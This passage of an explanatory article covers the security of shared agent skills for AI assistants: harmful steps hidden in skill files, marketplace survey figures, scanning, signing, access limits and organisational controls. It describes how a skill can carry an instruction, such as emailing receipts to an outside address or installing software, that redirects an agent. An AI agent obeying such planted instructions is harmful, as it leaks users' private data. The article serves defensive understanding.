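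A harmful line can be hard to spot because it may look like office routine. Suppose an expense skill contains the step "Send a copy of each receipt to our accountants", followed by an email address. Many companies use outside accountants, so the step could be normal or a theft, depending on who owns the address. A reader can't tell that from the file.

The line may be in a reference file instead of SKILL.md. If the agent opens that file only in unusual cases, a test run with an ordinary claim would never reach it. A skill can also tell the agent to download and install other software, in which case the most dangerous part isn't in the folder when the user reads it. Anthropic suggests paying particular attention to scripts, images, software the skill depends on, and any instruction to connect to an outside site, even when the skill comes from a colleague.

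That advice is reasonable, but it is hard for somebody in the finance department to follow. She can judge whether a step about approvers is right but probably not whether a script is safe, and a colleague's name at the top of the skill will make her less inclined to check.

### How common are harmful skills?

Two large surveys from early 2026 give very different impressions of how safe shared skills are. *Agent Skills in the Wild* collected 42,447 skills from two public marketplaces and analysed 31,132 of them with a scanner that applies fixed rules to code and uses a language model to read the text. The scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills analysed. The most common were patterns that could expose data (13.3%) or give the agent more access than it needed (11.8%). In 5.2% of the skills, the patterns were serious enough to suggest malicious intent. Skills with scripts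 had about twice the odds of a vulnerability as those without.

*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* confirmed 157 malicious skills (0.16%) among 98,380 from two community registries by checking how they behaved. A single actor was responsible for just over half of the malicious skills.

These results are compatible. An honest author may create a vulnerability through carelessness, for example by writing a script that requests access to every folder when it needs only one. The 5.2% are skills that looked suspicious, while the 0.16% are those that the researchers could show to be harmful, and the researchers will have missed some. In the first survey, about 13% of the scanner's alarms were false, and it missed about 17% of the vulnerable skills in the sample used to test it. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the errors nearly cancel out, and the true share of vulnerable skills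 would be about 27%.

A skill chosen at random, then, has a small chance of being a deliberate attack and a considerable chance of being sloppy work. People tend to pick skills that look popular or carry a familiar brand, though, and attackers know this. The figures also cover the skills available rather than those people installed, and public collections have grown enormously since.

### Scanning, signing and limiting access

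On Enterprise plans, Anthropic can scan each third-party skill that a user uploads or edits. Most scans take a minute or two, and the user can't run a blocked skill until she has fixed the problem. Automatic scanning takes little time and is worth having, but many of its alarms can be false because malicious skills are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. If 160 of 100,000 skills were malicious, it would raise about 1,150 alarms, and only 152 would be real. A reviewer would find nothing wrong about seven times out of eight and might stop looking closely.

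Scanners also can't tell who owns the accountants' email address, and a scan for malicious content won't catch a wrong cost centre.

A publisher can sign a skill digitally, which lets software verify who released it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the skill is any good, because a publisher can sign a skill that was written carelessly. It also doesn't cover software that the skill downloads later.

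**Limiting what the agent can reach** works even if nobody has noticed the harmful line in a skill. If the expense agent can send data only to the company portal, it can't email receipts to a stranger, even if the skill includes an instruction to do so. The user or her employer has to set these limits, because the skill's author may be malicious. An agent without access to the employee's email is safer but less convenient, because she has to find the receipt herself.

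Skills a user has enabled in her Claude settings also load in Claude Code when she signs in with the same account, unless she turns this off. A skill she considered harmless in a chat window might then be available to an agent that can run commands on her computer.

### What organisations can do

Companies can already control who makes, shares and installs skills.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs |
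|---|---|---|
| Turn off skill creation | Employees adding faulty or dangerous skills | Nobody can save a skill for her own work |
| Turn off sharing | A bad skill passing from one colleague to the next | Everyone has to solve the same problem separately |
| Require review before publishing | Unchecked skills in the company's library | Reviewers' time, and slower corrections |
| Turn off recording in Codex | Private data in recordings | Codex can no longer operate desktop programs either |

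With the Codex setting in the last row, a company can't let its staff use approved skills on desktop programs while preventing them from recording new ones. Anthropic separates the two by not offering its recorder on Enterprise plans.

Administrators can also supply approved skills. According to Anthropic's *Skills for organizations, partners, the ecosystem*, these skills are on by default, though users can switch individual ones off. More recent settings let a company make a published skill compulsory. Similarly, OpenAI's Business administrators can offer plugins, which can contain skills, for members to install, or install them for everyone.

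Central review works best for skills that rarely change. When the author of a shared skill edits it, everyone who uses it gets the new version automatically the next time they run it. This quickly spreads useful corrections, such as a new portal address, but it also spreads her mistakes and any harmful changes made by someone who has taken over her account. A colleague who read the skill in October may be running different instructions in November. Users of a published skill stay on the approved version until a reviewer accepts the update. If finance closes a cost centre on Monday and the reviewer doesn't approve the change until Friday, agents will keep using the closed cost centre until then.

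Skills that work across products are harder to control centrally. Vaughan counts over 30 agent products that can read the same skill file. He describes a team in which one person records a skill in Codex on a Mac and saves it with the project's code, and teammates then use it in Claude Code on Linux or Cursor on Windows. The file reaches them without passing through either company's sharing settings. An organisation that shares skills this way would have to review changes to them as it reviews changes to code.

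Even a company that turned off skill creation couldn't stop an employee from keeping her eight steps in a document and pasting them into a prompt every month. Strict rules may push people to do this, and then no scanner or reviewer will see the text.

It would be better to divide the skill for expense claims in two. The finance department could write and maintain one approved skill with the rules that apply to everyone, such as which portal to use and when to attach a travel approval. Each employee would keep her own cost centre and approver in a standing instruction. The shared file would then contain nobody's private details, and a colleague could use it without charging his train tickets to another employee's cost centre.
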